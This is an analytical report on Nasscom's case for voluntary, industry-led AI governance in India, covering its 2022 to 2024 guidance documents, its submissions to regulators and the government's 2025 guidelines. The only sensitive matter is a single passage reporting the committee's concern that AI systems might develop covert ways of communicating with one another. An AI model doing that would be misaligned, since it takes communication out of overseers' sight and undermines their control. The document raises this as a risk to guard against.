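# Nasscom's case for voluntary, industry-led AI governance in India

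## What Nasscom is and what its voluntary guidelines ask of companies

Nasscom, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, is the trade association of India's technology industry. For several years it argued that India should govern artificial intelligence through self-regulation, voluntary guidelines and existing law rather than an early, binding AI law, which it thought would hold back innovation. To support this position, it published a resource kit for companies in October 2022, guidelines on generative AI in June 2023 and a handbook for developers in November 2024. But in October 2026 India's IT minister said that AI's risks now warrant a law, and Nasscom's chairman called voluntary approaches insufficient.

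### The association and its ties to government

Nasscom was founded in 1988. It had 397 members in 1995–96 and now has more than 3,000, according to Nasscom's *About Us*, which puts the industry's size at $254 billion. The members include Indian IT services firms, start-ups, software product companies and "global capability centres", which are multinationals' own engineering and back-office operations in India. When Nasscom released its generative AI guidelines in 2023, its chairperson was Anant Maheshwari, the president of Microsoft India, according to Communications Today's *Nasscom releases guidelines for responsible AI use*. So the association that wrote the guidelines represents both firms that sell AI models and firms that build on them.

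Nasscom's declared purpose includes lobbying, and its *What We Do* lists ease of doing business, technology policy and data policy among the subjects of its advocacy. Debjani Ghosh, its president at the time of the 2023 guidelines, told Deloitte that Nasscom works with the government towards a predictable and "win-win" regulatory environment.

Nasscom also runs programmes jointly with the government. In May 2020 the then IT minister launched a national AI portal, now called INDIAai, which collects articles, courses, case studies and company listings. Nasscom runs it with the National e-Governance Division, a unit of the IT ministry, as Shashi Kant Pandey reported at the launch. Nasscom later placed parts of its resource kit on this portal, under a government web address, where readers could easily mistake them for official rules.

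### Who makes AI policy, and some terms

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy. NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, published a national AI strategy in 2018 and seven principles for responsible AI in 2021, but it advises and cannot bind companies. It has suggested that an oversight body choose design standards with sectoral regulators, and that the state might make those standards compulsory when it buys AI. The sectoral regulators have enforcement powers, each in its own industry. The Reserve Bank of India covers banking, and other authorities cover securities, insurance and medical devices.

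*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts these arrangements by legal force. NITI Aayog's principles and the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY published in November 2025, are non-binding, while sectoral instruments vary in force. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is binding, though its duties take effect in phases that run to 2027. India has no AI regulator and no authority with enforcement powers specific to AI. It does have some binding rules on AI content. The law firm Morrison Foerster points to amendments of February 2026 that require online intermediaries to ensure that synthetic material, such as deepfakes, is labelled and traceable. Nasscom praised MeitY for leaving sectoral regulators "in the lead on enforcement and oversight", in a statement carried by The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025).

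Self-regulation means that companies, or their association, write the rules for their own conduct and see to compliance themselves. Voluntary guidelines are published rules of conduct that carry no legal penalty for those who ignore them. Binding rules are duties in law or regulation that a regulator or court can enforce. In a 2025 paper for the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Amlan Mohanty sets five conditions for calling a scheme self-regulation:

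- firms join freely;
- no court can enforce the scheme;
- a breach brings no civil or criminal penalty;
- the rules can vary with the sector and the type of company;
- government and civil society take part alongside industry.

Under the third condition, an industry body may still punish a member, for instance by expelling it. A voluntary scheme can therefore be enforced if its founders provide for such penalties.

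A horizontal AI law is a single law that covers AI in all sectors, as the European Union's AI Act does. Risk-based rules get stricter as the likelihood and severity of harm from a given use rise, so a system for diagnosing cancer would carry more duties than one for recommending films. The EU's act is also risk-based, but rules can be risk-based without being horizontal. For example, the Reserve Bank could write risk-based rules that apply only to banks.

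### The resource kit of 2022

Nasscom launched its Responsible AI Hub, a programme of training and policy work, together with a Responsible AI Resource Kit, which it describes as "self-regulation guidance and tools". Gupta's *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit* reports that Nasscom developed the kit with Fractal Analytics, Microsoft, Deloitte, Tata Consultancy Services and IBM Research. These companies therefore helped write guidance that would also cover them.

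The government supported the launch, and Abhishek Singh, then head of the National e-Governance Division, presided. According to OpenGov Asia, he said the biggest challenge in India was aligning business interests with the principles of responsible AI. The kit's principles apply to companies in any sector and include non-discrimination, reliability and safety, privacy, transparency, explainability and accountability.

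Two parts of the kit show how Nasscom expected a company to use it. With IndiaAI's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool*, a company rates each risk by likelihood, impact and velocity (how fast the risk would turn into harm). Its managers then decide whether to continue the project, stop it or watch it closely. According to its subtitle, the tool is meant to let enterprises "independently assess and monitor" their AI, which here means without an outside assessor. IndiaAI's *Responsible AI Architect's Guide* is for system designers. It runs from an early impact assessment through data collection, with a primer on common types of bias, to prototyping and testing.

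Nasscom's later handbook dates the Architect's Guide to 11 October 2022 and the risk tool to 11 October 2023. The second date looks like a mistake, since reports of the 2022 launch already use the wording of the tool's subtitle to describe the kit.

### The generative AI guidelines of June 2023

Nasscom issued guidelines on generative AI in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's public release. MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) gives the date as 5 June, while Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI* gives 6 June. The guidelines define generative AI as AI that can create "artefacts" such as images, text, audio and video. Nasscom drew on UNESCO's and the OECD's AI principles, NITI Aayog's work and its own resource kit.

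According to Haswani's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines for Responsible Generative AI Practices*, the harms Nasscom named include misinformation, intellectual property infringement, privacy violations, the spread of bias, large-scale disruption of lives and livelihoods, environmental damage and cyberattacks. Fox Mandal, a law firm, adds plagiarism in academic research.

Nasscom set separate duties for researchers, developers and users. Researchers should follow privacy norms and tell the public about a project's values, goals, motivations, methods, training data and tools. They should audit how they collect and use data, and check for harmful bias. An editorial in Business Standard also mentions safety tests in regulated environments and a request to publish findings openly where possible.

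Nasscom asked the most of developers. They should assess risks thoroughly and maintain internal oversight for as long as the system is in use. They should also disclose the sources of their data and algorithms, and describe how they built the system, what it can do and where it fails. They need not reveal trade secrets, and Haswani reports a further exception for legitimate concerns about public safety. Developers should follow data protection and intellectual property rules in training, be able to explain the system's outputs, and give people a way to complain and get redress. Nasscom asked the least of users, who should obey the terms of service, respect other people's rights and not spread disinformation.

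Some coverage made the guidelines sound like law. Business Standard wrote that disclosure "should be mandatory", and Fox Mandal wrote of what developers "must" do. Nasscom's own claims were more modest. It spoke of "normative obligations", and its stated aim, quoted in Law.asia's *Nasscom releases guidelines to define AI frameworks*, was to "promote and facilitate" responsible development. Frontline noted that the guidelines were not an operational manual, though Nasscom expected them to lead to more detailed standards and planned further editions. MediaNama immediately asked how companies would put the guidelines into practice, "if at all". MeitY's answer, in effect, was that industry should take responsibility for this. Its secretary at the time, Alkesh Kumar Sharma, urged technology companies to lead by example and govern themselves.

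### The Developer's Playbook of November 2024

On 29 November 2024, Nasscom launched more detailed guidance, a "voluntary framework" for developers (Nasscom, 2024). *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (Shekhar and Mithal, 2024) turned general duties into a long checklist. Raj Shekhar worked for Nasscom and Vibhav Mithal for the law firm Anand and Anand. They took comments from dozens of people, many at companies such as Infosys, Flipkart, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and others at universities and civil society groups such as the Centre for Internet and Society.

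The Playbook has three guides, one for each type of system. A discriminative model sorts data into classes or predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. A generative model produces text, images or other content. An application is finished software that contains one or more such models. Each guide lists the risks at each of four stages of a system's life and gives "risk mitigation prompts", which are steps for the developer to take or questions to settle.

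| Stage | Main risks | Examples of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The system does not suit its purpose; nobody is clearly accountable | Write down the purpose, the people affected and the types of error; fix roles in contracts |
| Collection, processing and usage of data | Breaches of privacy law; biased, dangerous or illegal outputs; unauthorised use of data; data leaks | Obtain consent; use representative data; exclude child abuse and weapons material |
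| Designing, development and testing | Misuse of another firm's model or code; weak security; lack of openness about how the system works | Attack the system to find its weaknesses ("red teaming"); build in a kill switch; publish documentation |
| Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | Uncontrolled release; malicious or unintended use | Release to a small group first; watch for changes in performance; handle complaints; plan how to withdraw the system |

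The guides for discriminative models and for applications list fourteen risks each. The guide for generative models lists twelve, because it leaves out unexplainable outputs and uninterpretable models. It also lacks the prompt for "human fallback", meaning a person who can take over from the system. The Playbook gives no reason for the difference. A company that only builds a language model is therefore not prompted to consider explanations, which are left to whoever turns the model into a product.

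Shekhar and Mithal say a developer should ask experts whether the law or ethical norms demand an explanation. They see the greatest need where fundamental rights, life or safety are involved, and say the explanation should suit the recipient's technical knowledge.

According to its preface, the Playbook is not an "accountability framework" for dividing responsibility among the companies involved in a system, and developers should not read any prompt in an "absolute or rigid" way. Some prompts may not apply, because a developer who releases an open-source model may have no means of monitoring it afterwards, and the maker of a general-purpose model may be unable to foresee its uses. Many prompts also use loose wording, such as "check", "consider", "discuss" or "consult appropriate experts". The glossary defines a developer as a natural person, so the intended reader is an engineer who checks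 whether their employer has a complaints procedure but may have no power to create one.

Other prompts restate legal duties, which bind companies even though the Playbook is voluntary. The prompts on consent, for example, follow the data protection act. If a company cannot technically erase personal data, or stop processing it after someone withdraws consent, the Playbook tells it to record the difficulty for internal assessors or external auditors. Such a record may be useful evidence of good faith, but a voluntary handbook cannot release a company from a statutory duty.

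Abhishek Singh, by then an additional secretary at MeitY, wrote the foreword. He presented voluntary adherence partly as a way to prepare the industry for "evolving regulations", which suggests that he did not expect governance to remain purely voluntary. Three weeks after the launch, the government told the upper house of Parliament that it wanted organisations to follow good practices voluntarily and that Nasscom was working with industry on voluntary guidelines (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

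### An invented example: an assistant for loan questions

Suppose a small start-up downloads an open language model and trains it further on a bank's product leaflets and old chats between the bank's staff and customers. It sells the bank an assistant that answers questions about loans in Hindi and English. The assistant then tells borrowers that they can repay early without a charge, although some of their contracts impose one.

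With the 2022 kit, the start-up would have rated this risk before launch. A wrong answer about charges is fairly likely, costs each borrower a moderate sum and spreads fast, because the assistant may repeat it to everyone who asks. Under the Architect's Guide, the team would have assessed the impact early and tested the prototype. The start-up's own managers would then have read the results and decided whether to go ahead.

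Under the 2023 guidelines, the start-up counts as a developer. It should assess the risks, keep someone in charge of oversight after the sale, disclose where its training data came from and what the assistant gets wrong, and give borrowers a way to complain. It should also be able to explain an answer, perhaps by showing which clause in the leaflet the assistant relied on. Outsiders could spot some failings from the disclosures if the start-up made them, but otherwise the start-up would be checking itself.

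Two of the Playbook's guides apply: the one for generative models, because the start-up retrains one, and the one for applications. The data stage matters most at first because the old chats contain personal data, and the start-up must find out whether it needs the customers' consent to train on them. During testing it should try to provoke false answers in both languages, keep the results for assessors or auditors, and follow any standards the Reserve Bank has set. At release it should start with a small group of customers, tell them they are talking to a machine, publish the assistant's known limits, and be ready to withdraw it.

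It is less clear whether the assistant needs human fallback. Nasscom recommends it "especially" in high-risk contexts but does not say whether loan advice counts as high-risk. The start-up would have to decide that itself, with a commercial interest in the cheaper answer. If it later built a model to predict who will repay, the guide for discriminative models would also apply, and the case for explanations would be much stronger.

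Nasscom takes no action if the start-up does none of this. The Playbook has no register of adopters, reporting duty or sanctions, and it leaves the choice of any external auditor to the company. The published accounts of the 2023 guidelines mention no inspector or penalty either. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024) found no Indian law specific to AI, but general laws on information technology, consumer protection and personal data still apply. The Reserve Bank supervises the bank, so the regulator's requirements would probably reach the start-up as clauses in its contract with the bank. A borrower who had paid an unexpected charge could complain to the bank or rely on consumer law, but could not enforce anything in Nasscom's three documents.

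## Nasscom's argument against an early AI law, and how it changed from 2018 to 2025

Nasscom made its case against an early AI law piecemeal, mostly in replies to government consultations. The most detailed reply is *NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI)* (2022), written with the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a data protection body Nasscom had set up. Nasscom's statement welcoming MeitY's 2025 Guidelines gave a much shorter version, eleven months before its chairman called voluntary approaches insufficient. The argument has five premises that fit together well, though Nasscom did not number them.

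### Five premises

One premise of Nasscom's argument is that AI changes too fast and varies too much for a detailed statute. Nasscom and DSCI told the telecom regulator that the field was too immature to mandate a single way of practising responsible AI. They also doubted that lawmakers could define AI usefully. A broad definition might catch ordinary software, and any definition would have to change with the technology, which is why UNESCO declined to adopt one in its recommendation on AI ethics. They thought the European Commission's draft AI Act illustrated the problem, because its general definition clarified little and a list of applications in its annexes determined what it covered. They preferred to define the product. For example, a rule on self-driving cars should reward safe driving and penalise harm from unsafe driving, without having to settle whether the car counts as AI.

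Early rules also cost money, which small firms can least afford. When the regulator asked about accrediting AI products and keeping a list of prequalified suppliers, NASSCOM and DSCI replied that either scheme might keep start-ups out of the market. They also warned that disproportionate intervention could hold back India's AI industry, and that India-specific standards would make it harder for Indian companies to sell abroad. They did not quantify any of these effects. Their comment about start-ups concerned accreditation and procurement, so applying it to an AI law is an inference, though a natural one.

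Nasscom also argued that existing laws and regulators already deal with most harms. NASSCOM and DSCI listed laws on telecoms, information technology, crime, copyright, patents, competition and consumer protection. They also recalled Nasscom's 2020 view that if a sector has its own regulator, that regulator could handle problems AI causes there. For the start-up's loan assistant, that would be the Reserve Bank. But in 2022 India had no personal data protection law, a large gap that NASSCOM and DSCI themselves pointed out, and they called such a law essential. Nasscom's alternative to an AI law therefore included a new binding data protection statute with its own regulator. Parliament passed the statute in 2023.

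In 2025, Nasscom stressed above all that rules should respond to harms that have occurred. Nasscom (2025) asked the government to mitigate "real and observable harms", and in November it praised the 2025 Guidelines for not regulating "hypothetical harms", according to Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025). The reasoning is presumably that lawmakers who guess at a danger may burden harmless products and still miss the dangers that do arise. In 2022, NASSCOM and DSCI had made a similar point in economic terms, saying that governments should legislate only after identifying a market failure to correct.

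The last premise is that the companies that build AI systems know how those systems fail and which tests an engineer can carry out. Nasscom and DSCI offered the telecom regulator two examples of such work, Nasscom's Architect's Guide and a 2021 handbook on data protection for AI developers that DSCI had helped write, and suggested that a future data protection regulator learn from it. Nasscom also drew on this expertise when TEC, an official telecom standards body, drafted a method for rating the robustness of AI systems in telecom networks in November 2024, and suggested ways to make the draft more usable.

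According to Lokmat Times, Nasscom therefore proposed that the government first rely on existing statutes, then find the real gaps, amend particular laws to close them, and only after that consider a horizontal AI law. Voluntary measures would operate in the meantime.

Most of this reasoning also applies outside AI. In February 2025, India's securities regulator proposed that companies file a new report on digital assurance, with an auditor's opinion. Nasscom asked which regulatory gap the report would fill and requested at least six more months to comply. It has also objected to terms of self-regulation, asking for lighter burdens in a draft standard on self-governance for online shopping.

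### Delay, or no AI law at all

Some of these premises hold only for a time. The claim that AI is too young to regulate will stop applying as the technology matures. The cost to start-ups is also a reason to wait until the industry is stronger, although lighter duties for small firms would address that concern without a delay.

The objection that AI is too varied for a horizontal law is more lasting. NASSCOM and DSCI gave the example of self-driving cars and surgical robots, which will still have little in common in twenty years. If variety is the problem, it will never be time for a horizontal law, though it may well be time for separate rules on cars and on robots. But the two bodies supported this objection with a claim that was soon outdated. They wrote on 4 November 2022 that developers build AI systems for specific tasks in specific domains and not as "general-purpose" systems. OpenAI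 released ChatGPT on 30 November. The regulator had asked them about general models such as GPT-3 in the same consultation, and they did not answer directly.

If existing law covers most harms from AI, India might also never need an AI law. In 2022 Nasscom did not know whether existing law did this. Nasscom and DSCI recommended a study of where laws such as those on finance and health fell short in dealing with harm from AI. Such a study might have led to a few amendments or to something much larger.

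The argument for waiting until harm is observed justifies only a delay, and once harm occurs it becomes an argument for a law. It also depends on someone recording the harm, but NASSCOM and DSCI proposed no system for recording AI incidents in 2022. Without one, a government may wait a long time for evidence. Industry's knowledge is a reason to let engineers help draft a standard, but the standard need not be voluntary, since a ministry could make it compulsory.

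Together, the premises make a decent case for postponing a horizontal law but a weak one for ruling it out. Nasscom's wording fits postponement, since it placed such a law last in the order but did not reject it.

### 2018 to 2020: from opportunity to the first objections

Around 2018 Nasscom wrote about AI mainly as a business opportunity. In *India Must Act Now If It Wants To Play A Role*, a post she wrote as president-designate, Ghosh cited a PwC estimate that AI would make global GDP 14 per cent higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. She described a race for leadership in which China had just announced its plan to come first by 2030. Nasscom's *Artificial Intelligence Primer 2018* collected innovations and uses from across industries and took its case studies from entries for Nasscom's own AI awards.

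In 2018, the think tank NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* as a discussion paper. It deliberately left out execution and cost because NITI Aayog wanted wider consultation on them. Nasscom replied that the strategy should focus on economic development and specify its measures of success. It also welcomed a strong role for government in setting up institutions. Nasscom's texts from 2018, as far as they are known, contain no explicit position on AI regulation, and its support for growth doesn't show that it already opposed an early AI law.

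Nasscom's objections were explicit by November 2020. A government committee on AI standards had proposed an "AI stack", a common framework for India covering everything from data to algorithms. Nasscom (2020) found its purpose unclear and doubted that anyone could build it, because the committee seemed to want everything in the stack monitored and regulated. The committee had also suggested algorithmic audits and a cross-sector AI regulator, but Nasscom said neither had "adequate justification". It asked instead for ministries to coordinate their work on AI, for standards that match those abroad, and for companies to decide whether to open their algorithms.

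Later that month NITI Aayog proposed an oversight body that would advise existing regulators on responsible AI. Nasscom (2020) asked its members whether such a body was necessary "at this stage" and how effective it could be. In its reply of 15 December, Nasscom was more open to regulation than in its comments six weeks earlier. It suggested that India consider a risk-based regulatory model like the five-level system of Germany's Data Ethics Commission. It also wanted the proposed body to help develop a market of qualified auditors who could independently examine high-risk uses.

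The German system imposes no special duties at its lowest level, but it provides for official approval before use in the middle and for complete or partial bans at the top. Nasscom's two replies are compatible, since a company may reasonably oppose audits of every algorithm but accept them for dangerous ones. Still, at the end of 2020 Nasscom recommended that India look at a scheme with binding rules at its upper levels, and it asked for outside auditors, which its later handbook left optional.

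### The submission to the telecom regulator, November 2022

In August 2022, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) put 39 questions to the public, several of which went well beyond telecoms. It asked whether India needed an authority, for telecoms or for all sectors, to check compliance with AI requirements, and whether existing law could provide for that authority or a new AI law would be better.

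NASSCOM and DSCI responded that Parliament should first pass a data protection law. The regulator created by that law could then explain to AI developers how it applied to them and work with other authorities on AI risks. Next, the government should assess risks in detail, starting with high-risk uses. The two bodies saw limited value in a general list of AI risks, because a credit-scoring model poses very different risks from a model for designing phone networks. They still wanted every sector to use the same assessment method, and again proposed the German commission's framework. They said assessors should consider both the sector and the intended use, with attention to safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights.

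After that, officials should compare the risks with existing law. If they found a gap, they should design a precise measure to fill it, which need not be a regulation. NASSCOM and DSCI thought self-regulation could work, or co-regulation, in which the state and industry share the task.

This would have given the government substantial work. A risk assessment of this kind can also classify a use as high-risk before the product has hurt anyone. The 2022 position is therefore more favourable to preventive rules than a demand for observed harm would be, although the same submission recommends "resisting over-regulation in anticipation".

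NASSCOM and DSCI said that any regulator for AI compliance, sectoral or common, was premature. They wanted an independent office to coordinate policy. TRAI had counted 14 AI initiatives across government in its paper, and the office would stop them duplicating one another, run joint consultations and promote research and skills. NASSCOM and DSCI had "no final position" on whether the office needed a new law. They first wanted to know where existing laws failed to deal with harm and which innovations those laws were blocking.

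NASSCOM and DSCI distinguished throughout between helping an industry and regulating it. TRAI had named three situations that called for "regulatory intervention", including one in which an industry cannot realise the full potential of AI. NASSCOM and DSCI objected that a government can support an industry without regulating it, as the Startup India programme does.

Their concerns went beyond the burdens on private companies. TRAI had described how telecom operators could supply call records to other sectors for AI development, and the two bodies warned of privacy risks if this happened at scale without a data protection law. In the same answer in which they rejected accreditation for suppliers, they also urged TRAI to look at the government's own use of AI, which can interfere with fundamental rights in ways that a private product cannot.

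NASSCOM and DSCI wanted detailed rules for one of TRAI's proposals, a regulatory sandbox, which temporarily exempts a company from certain rules while it tests a product. To give participating firms certainty, they asked for written provisions on how to apply, how far the exemption goes, what officials weigh in granting it, how long it lasts, what the company must report afterwards and how officials can revoke it. A critic might argue that consumers would want similar certainty about the rules themselves.

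### 2023 and 2024: responsible AI and trust

In 2022 Nasscom and DSCI agreed with TRAI that worries about AI slow its adoption. If so, responsible conduct helps sales, which gives companies a motive to behave well without a law. Nasscom's 2023 guidelines and 2024 Playbook carry no penalties, so they depend heavily on that motive.

Ghosh's earlier post had been about who would win the race, but her emphasis had changed by then. She called 2023 the year of AI and said it had brought out opportunities and risks, according to DT Next's *Indian biz gearing up for responsible AI adoption*. In a piece that Nasscom listed in January 2024, she wrote that people are not "mere bystanders" in AI's progress and that their decisions will shape it.

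Nasscom also surveyed more than 500 senior executives to measure companies' progress on responsible AI. DT Next reports that nearly 60 per cent of the businesses either had mature responsible AI policies or had started formal steps towards them. About 30 per cent were aware of the issue but had no formal strategy. The first figure is hard to use as evidence for self-regulation, because it combines companies that have working policies with companies that have only begun. The executives were also describing their own firms, and having a policy does not ensure that a company's products are safe.

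Nasscom went into technical detail on one kind of harm, that from synthetic media such as deepfakes. This was the focus of a closed workshop on reducing harm to users from AI, which Nasscom held for the government in February 2024. Nasscom (2024) lists officials from MeitY, the telecom department and the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser among those present. Industry experts explained how well software could detect malicious media, and described "content provenance" projects, which attach a record of origin to a file. The workshop is an example of the fifth premise, because companies told officials what was technically possible before the officials wrote rules on it. It also let companies make their case early and in private, and academics are the only other people from outside government whom Nasscom mentions.

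### The 2025 submissions on MeitY's draft

MeitY published an official subcommittee's draft report on AI governance, and Nasscom posted its response on 4 March 2025, according to its index of policy posts. Nasscom's first complaint was that the draft was out of date. The subcommittee had started work in November 2023 and, as far as Nasscom could tell, finished in early 2024, so the draft missed a year of developments abroad.

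Nasscom proposed a "two-pronged approach" that would support innovation and growth while mitigating real and observable harms. It advised the government to avoid prescriptive frameworks, to prepare for developments in key overseas markets and to give priority to AI models for Indian uses. Overseas markets matter to Nasscom because its members sell software services around the world and must follow foreign rules whatever India decides. Nasscom also commented on the draft's coordination mechanism, its proposed database of AI incidents, voluntary commitments and copyright, but its published summary does not give its view on each.

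DSCI sent a separate response, and its *Summary* is more specific. DSCI supported the incident database provided that reporting was voluntary and unpunished, and that public entries did not identify the reporting organisation. It wanted AI incidents, which include bias and misinformation, to be clearly distinguished from cybersecurity breaches, and it suggested that an AI body such as the proposed AI Safety Institute might be better suited to run the database. DSCI said accountability rules should consider each party's role and the setting in which a system operates. Users would also have to take some care, particularly over misinformation and copyright.

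DSCI also acknowledged that deleting personal data, or honouring a withdrawal of consent, may not be technically feasible for advanced models, because they process patterns and do not store separate personal records. This complicates the reliance on existing law. In 2022, DSCI had joined Nasscom in wanting a data protection law before anything else. Once India had one, DSCI doubted that some of the law's central ideas would work on the newest systems, and recommended technical substitutes such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can pick out an individual's data.

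### How consistent Nasscom was

According to Lokmat Times, Nasscom said in November 2025 that the new Guidelines put into practice a model that industry, led by Nasscom, had "consistently proposed". The record supports this claim on institutions. Nasscom objected to a horizontal regulator in 2020, called one premature in 2022 and welcomed the absence of an "over-centralised regulator" in 2025. It asked for better coordination between ministries in 2020 and 2022, and in all three years it was concerned about how well India would fit with foreign standards and markets.

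Nasscom added liability and incident reporting to its argument late. In 2022, Nasscom and DSCI said that regulation should penalise harm from unsafe driving, but they had no general scheme for dividing responsibility among the companies behind a system. By November 2025, Nasscom counted graded liability and a non-punitive incident reporting system among the central parts of good risk policy. Under graded liability, responsibility varies with an actor's role, the risk and the care taken. The incident system made the argument more coherent, because a government that intends to regulate on evidence needs a way to collect it.

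Nasscom's account of risk changed most. In December 2020 it offered the German five-level system as a model for regulation. Recalling that advice two years later, Nasscom and DSCI described the system as a framework for understanding risk, which is a weaker recommendation. In 2025 DSCI still wanted stricter oversight of high-risk applications and cited the EU's AI Act as an example to follow, while Nasscom summarized its own advice on risk as mitigating harms that people can already observe.

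## How far the Indian government agreed with Nasscom

In April 2023 the government was, if anything, less willing to regulate AI than Nasscom was. Business Standard reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told the lower house of Parliament that AI carried ethical concerns and risks, but that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI. Five months earlier Nasscom had asked for a risk assessment that might lead to new rules. By November 2025 their positions were very close. In 2026 the government began to move towards a law.

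### July 2023 to January 2025

The telecom regulator disagreed with both Nasscom and the government. In 2022 NASSCOM and DSCI had told it that an AI regulator was premature. In its recommendations of 20 July, TRAI (2023) proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, an independent statutory body that would write AI regulations. It wanted the government to create this body "immediately", according to Telangana Today's *TRAI moots setting up of statutory authority immediately* (2023). It also wanted legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. Nasscom was less opposed to those obligations than to the authority, since the German scheme it had recommended in 2020 also has binding rules at its upper levels. But TRAI can only recommend, and the government did not create the authority.

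MeitY then briefly went much further than Nasscom wanted. In an advisory of 1 March 2024, it told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. This amounted to a licensing scheme, and MeitY announced it without any new statute. On 15 March it replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label the output of such models as possibly unreliable. The episode is a problem for companies that oppose an AI law for the sake of predictability, because a ministry that works through advisories can change its demands within two weeks.

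By December 2024, Vaishnaw had softened his position from the previous year. He told the lower house that the government was "open to the idea" of an AI law but would need a lot of consensus, according to NDTV's *Government Open To New Law On AI Regulation*.

The draft governance report of January 2025 was closer to Nasscom's position. A subcommittee working under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser wrote the draft, which proposed a committee of ministries to coordinate AI policy because authorities were each examining AI on their own. Internet Governance Project (2025), an American research group's commentary on the draft, supported relying on existing law. Gender discrimination is already illegal in India, for example, so anyone who can prove that an AI application discriminates by gender can challenge it. Nasscom had long asked for both coordination and reliance on existing law.

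### The 2025 Guidelines

MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft and appointed a new committee in July 2025 to review them. The resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* were published on 5 November.

The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance by a Reserve Bank committee. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable design, and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third, innovation over restraint, is closest to Nasscom's outlook. It gives responsible innovation priority over caution when all other things are equal. That is rarely the case, so the principle can settle few disputes by itself.

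The recommendations fall under six pillars. Two of these, infrastructure and capacity building, are mostly about helping the industry grow, and include tax rebates and subsidised computing for small firms. The other four are policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions.

An AI Governance Group of officials and regulators, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy across government, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and study risks. The drafting committee gave none of these bodies the power to punish a company and left enforcement to sectoral regulators. It suggested TRAI as a member of the Governance Group, a much smaller change than creating the authority TRAI had proposed.

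The committee preferred to govern companies' conduct through voluntary measures such as codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification. It wanted to offer firms that adopt them official recognition, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes. It also wanted to put some pressure on them through transparency reports, monitoring by competitors and civil society, and hearings before regulators or parliamentary committees. Nasscom's Playbook has no comparable system of rewards and pressure.

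Like Nasscom, the committee favoured graded liability. Indian law protects online intermediaries from liability for other people's content if they do not select or modify it, but the committee thought this immunity would not cover many AI systems, because they generate or modify content themselves.

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to learn which harms occur in India. It would collect reports from local databases run by sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies. Organisations could report their own failures confidentially and without the threat of penalties. Officials would use the reports to develop a risk framework for India.

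The committee concluded that existing laws could deal with many of the risks, but it saw an "urgent need" to look for gaps in them. For example, it wanted the government to check whether the law against prenatal sex selection covers AI models that could reveal the sex of a foetus by analysing radiology images.

The Guidelines would change little in law for the start-up with the loan assistant. It should publish a transparency report, offer borrowers an accessible way to complain, and report to the database the assistant's wrong answers about charges. The Reserve Bank would still enforce any rules, and a borrower could not sue over a breach of the Guidelines.

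### The "near-verbatim" match

Nasscom welcomed the statement that India did not need a separate AI law, calling it a "near-verbatim reflection of our position", according to Lokmat Times. The two sets of recommendations match on most subjects.

| Subject | Nasscom's position by 2025 | The committee's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AI law | Existing statutes first, then targeted amendments, a horizontal law last | No separate law for now; amendments in the medium term, new laws in the long term |
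| Regulator | Coordination between ministries, no central regulator | A coordinating group, with enforcement by sectoral regulators |
| Conduct of companies | Voluntary measures | Voluntary measures, some of which may become mandatory as the industry matures |
| Incidents | Reporting without punishment; DSCI also wanted a clear line between AI incidents and cybersecurity breaches | Reporting without punishment, with some use of existing cybersecurity channels |
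| Liability | Graded | Graded |
| Future risks | No regulation of hypothetical harms | Priority for present harm, but also safeguards against loss of control |

However, Nasscom's version of the committee's sentence about a law keeps the reference to timing but leaves out an important condition about risk. The committee wrote that a separate law was not needed "at this stage", and that this followed from "the current assessment of risks". On the committee's reasoning, the case for a law could become stronger within months if the risks grew, even if the industry was still young.

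The committee also expected voluntary measures to produce evidence for binding rules, and said that sectoral regulators might later enforce some of these measures as minimum requirements. Some of its recommendations went further. Those on accountability include a mandate for complaints procedures, and those on risk include required human oversight in sensitive sectors. Nasscom could accept some of this, since its own 2023 guidelines ask developers to handle complaints, although a mandate would no longer be self-regulation.

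Nasscom's reading of the committee's position on hypothetical harms was only partly right. The committee advised regulators to put "real and present harm" first and to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless necessary, which would rule out most schemes like the one of March 2024. But it also discussed AI systems that might develop covert ways of communicating with one another, and it asked for audit trails, human control at critical decision points and research into future risks.

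Nasscom acknowledged some differences over the breadth of the voluntary commitments, the practical details of sandboxes and incident reports, and whether some mechanisms would be unified or spread across several bodies. It described these as "matters of implementation rather than philosophy", according to The Mainstream's *Nasscom says India’s AI guidelines focus on coordination, not control* (2025).

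Nasscom still had three requests. One was for a single reporting interface for privacy, cybersecurity and safety. Indian companies must already report cybersecurity incidents to the national response team within six hours. A bank whose chatbot leaked customer data after an attack might also have to deal with the data protection board, the Reserve Bank and the new database. Nasscom also wanted clear routes for companies to show that they conform to a voluntary commitment. Without them, companies cannot easily prove to customers that they conform, and others can falsely claim to.

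The remaining request was for a detailed programme for sandboxes and for building safety tools. The committee had offered firms in a sandbox "reasonable legal immunities" if they published what they tested, what safeguards they used and what risks they observed. It did not say which laws the immunities would cover or for how long, details of the kind Nasscom and DSCI had asked TRAI to write down in 2022.

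### Agreement and influence

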